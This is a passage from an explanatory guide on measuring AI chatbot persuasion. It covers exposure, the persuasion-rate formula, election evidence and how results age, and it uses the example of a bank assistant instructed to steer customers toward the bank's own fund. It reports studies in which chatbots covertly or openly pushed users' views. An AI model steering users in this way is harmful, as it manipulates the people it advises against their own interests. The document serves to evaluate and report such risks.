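| Method | People reached | Share exposed | Effect per exposure | Votes gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
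| A month of YouTube adverts | 42 million | 100% | 0.05 points | 21,000 |
| Paid chats with a survey panel | 110,000 | 100% | 5 points | 5,500 |
| Meta adverts offering $1 for a chat | 130 million | 0.88% | 5 points | 57,000 |

The adverts gain nearly four times as many votes as the panel chats, even though each chat is a hundred times as persuasive as an advert. The last row is an extrapolation from a small trial in which 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 had a conversation of at least two messages.

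Chen and colleagues also estimated that a vote would cost $48–74 through a chatbot and $100 through adverts. That comparison depends heavily on how much of each survey effect is assumed to survive in real life. For adverts, they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals and used the lowest answer, 1%. The median answer, 14%, would reduce the cost of a vote through adverts to about $7. They did not discount the chatbot's effect, and acknowledge that this may favour the chatbot. If only 14% of that effect survived, the chatbot's cheapest votes would cost about $340 each.

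*Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, 2025) combined experiments on 18,725 people with predictions for 13,206 links to estimate how Facebook posts affected people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine. According to CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre, posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more to discourage each person who saw them, but unflagged posts that cast doubt on vaccines had a larger overall effect because far more people saw them. The unflagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 for flagged posts. More than 50 million people viewed a single newspaper article about a doctor who died after a vaccination.

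The vaccine figures still depend on survey experiments for the effect of each viewing, so they share some of the weaknesses of forced exposure. The general point, that exposure matters more than persuasiveness, is more secure. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while persuasiveness seldom varies that much.

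Evaluators can also work backwards from a field result. The *persuasion rate* estimates what share of the people who could still be won over were persuaded by exposure:

persuasion rate = difference in outcome ÷ (difference in share exposed × share who would not have acted anyway)

In the bank's study, where everyone discussed the fund, 30% of steered users and 24% of neutral users bought it. The persuasion rate is 0.06 ÷ (1 × 0.76) = 7.9%. If a field trial found a difference of only 0.6 points, but 10% of steered customers had discussed the fund, the rate would still be 0.006 ÷ (0.10 × 0.76) = 7.9%. The assistant would be equally persuasive among customers who discussed the fund, but only a tenth of steered customers would have done so.

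The calculated rate depends heavily on the exposure figure. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political rhetoric, applied this formula to donations and found a rate of 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached, and about 9.45% if it reached a tenth of them. The bank can count exposed customers from its own logs, which record who discussed the fund.

### The debate about real-world influence

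Several researchers share Kalla's view that getting people's attention is the main obstacle. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, doubts that many people would choose a long political chat with a persuasive AI over a 15- or 30-second advert. Tappin co-wrote the *Levers* and expert-persuader studies, so this doubt doesn't come only from people who reject the experiments.

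Some evidence from the 2026 American midterm elections suggests that few voters engage with AI campaign messages, though some of those who do engage at length. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported that one Democratic firm had sent more than 3 million messages, which led to over 35,000 conversations, about one for every 86 messages. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites another campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied to its chatbots. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more.

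Tadepalli also argues that persuasion by AI should have shown up in the election results. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated adverts, yet Democrats did about four points better than the polls predicted in key races. This is much weaker evidence, because AI-generated adverts are still adverts and polls can be wrong for many reasons. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts.

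One reply to the sceptics is that exposure will grow. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and a company that controls a popular chatbot would not need to pay for their attention. The covert arm of Kalla's study tested something close to this case, since users already had the chatbot and it tried to persuade them when the topic came up. The small effect is evidence that an existing audience is not enough for large-scale persuasion, at least for one policy over eight weeks.

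Longer use could have different effects. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers who study partisan media have generally accepted both that its effects fade quickly and that they add up with repeated exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations with an AI would sustain or increase its effect.

Another reply is that small effects matter when they reach many people. An effect of 1 percentage point across 10 million users would change 100,000 answers. However, Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects would partly cancel out in a population with mixed views. A chatbot that pushed everyone the same way could shift the total and might decide a close vote, but people who change their answer in a survey may not change their vote. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), an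 AFP news report, quotes the researcher David Rand making this point about experiments in which roughly one in ten Canadian and Polish participants, and one in 25 Americans, switched their voting intention.

Kalla's result may not apply to every chatbot, mainly because purchases and personal advice differ from politics. A shopper raises the subject herself, wants a recommendation and may act on it before the conversation ends, so low exposure and the fading of persuasive effects offer her little protection. The shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which open persuasion worked well, resembles this case. But participants received payment and the book, so the experiment doesn't show what people would do with their own money. The bank's case falls between politics and shopping, because customers who ask about funds want advice but can take weeks to decide.

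Tappin raises the separate problem that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what people would have done without it. Suppose the bank's assistant replaces branch advisers who pushed the same fund harder. Steering would still raise ratings by 6 points compared with a neutral assistant, yet introducing the steering assistant might reduce sales of the fund. The 6-point difference measures the effect of the sales instructions, not the effect of the bank's decision to use the assistant.

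The choice of comparison also matters legally, because the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation concerns decisions that people "would not have otherwise taken". Tappin finds no guidance on whether "otherwise" means a neutral version of the same AI, another source of advice or no AI at all. The bank should therefore name its comparison whenever it reports an effect.

### How results age

A study tests particular models on particular people at one time, and its results may not hold as models and people change. In their 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as human videos and campaign adverts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support by about 13 percentage points for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower tuition fees. Ten months later, Chen and colleagues reported that newer models raised support by 20.3 points and beat the campaign advert. The instructions and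 participants also differed between the studies, so better models may not explain the whole increase. Even so, the earlier conclusion no longer held for the models on sale in spring 2026.

Users also change, and the same model can become less persuasive if they grow suspicious of it. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. A short message saying that the model was biased against the participant's political party made these corrections 28% less persuasive, and people who saw it pushed back more. If politicians keep attacking AI companies as partisan, experiments run when users were less suspicious may overstate how much chatbots influence people, whether that influence is helpful or harmful.

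Familiarity with AI models could make people harder or easier to persuade. People who have read about manipulative chatbots may resist them, much as the general warning in Orchinik and Rand's experiments reduced opinion change. But after two years of good advice from an assistant, users may stop checking what it tells them. Detection scores can also shift, for instance if a scandal makes customers more likely to suspect every assistant.

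### When to measure again

The bank should repeat the test when it changes the model, the assistant's instructions or its tools, for example by adding a voice or memory of earlier conversations. It should also repeat the test before offering the assistant to a new group of customers, and after public events that could change how much people trust it. Some changes are gradual, so it is also useful to schedule tests in advance. Given how much changed in ten months, a year is a reasonable maximum between tests while models are improving this fast.

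If possible, the bank should run the old and new assistants side by side on new users, with a neutral version of each. Suppose steering by the old assistant moved people by 6 points last year and by 4 now, while steering by the new one moves them by 7. The new assistant is 3 points more persuasive among today's users, and the old one's decline suggests that customers or their circumstances have changed. Testing only the new assistant would show a rise of 1 point and hide both changes. The side-by-side comparison requires continued access to the old model, which its supplier may withdraw.

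A repeat test can miss substantial changes. With 600 users per group and the same 12 questions, the difference between two years' effects has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the bank would have 80% power only for changes of about 3.7 points or more. A rise from 6 points to 8 could therefore be reported as "no significant change since last year".

### What a report must state

The expert-persuader study is a good model for reporting. Hackenburg and colleagues state that they collected the main data between 16 October 2025 and 13 May 2026, name all six AI models, and describe who took part, what they earned and how long they talked. An evaluator's report should include at least:

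- *Users:* how the evaluators recruited and paid them, their country and experience with AI, and what they knew about the test
- *Dates:* when the conversations took place and when the evaluators measured each outcome
- *Model:* the exact version, instructions, settings and tools, for the steering and neutral versions alike
- *Setting:* who chose the topic, how long people had to stay, whether they could consult other sources, and whether their own money was at stake
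- *Exposure:* the share of ordinary users who have this kind of conversation, or a plain statement that nobody has measured it

The bank might report its main result like this: "In November 2026, 1,200 paid UK volunteers discussed one of 12 assigned questions about saving and investing with the assistant. Steering raised their ratings of our fund immediately after the discussion by 6 points compared with a neutral version of the assistant. We have not measured how many customers ask such questions, or what they later do with their savings."
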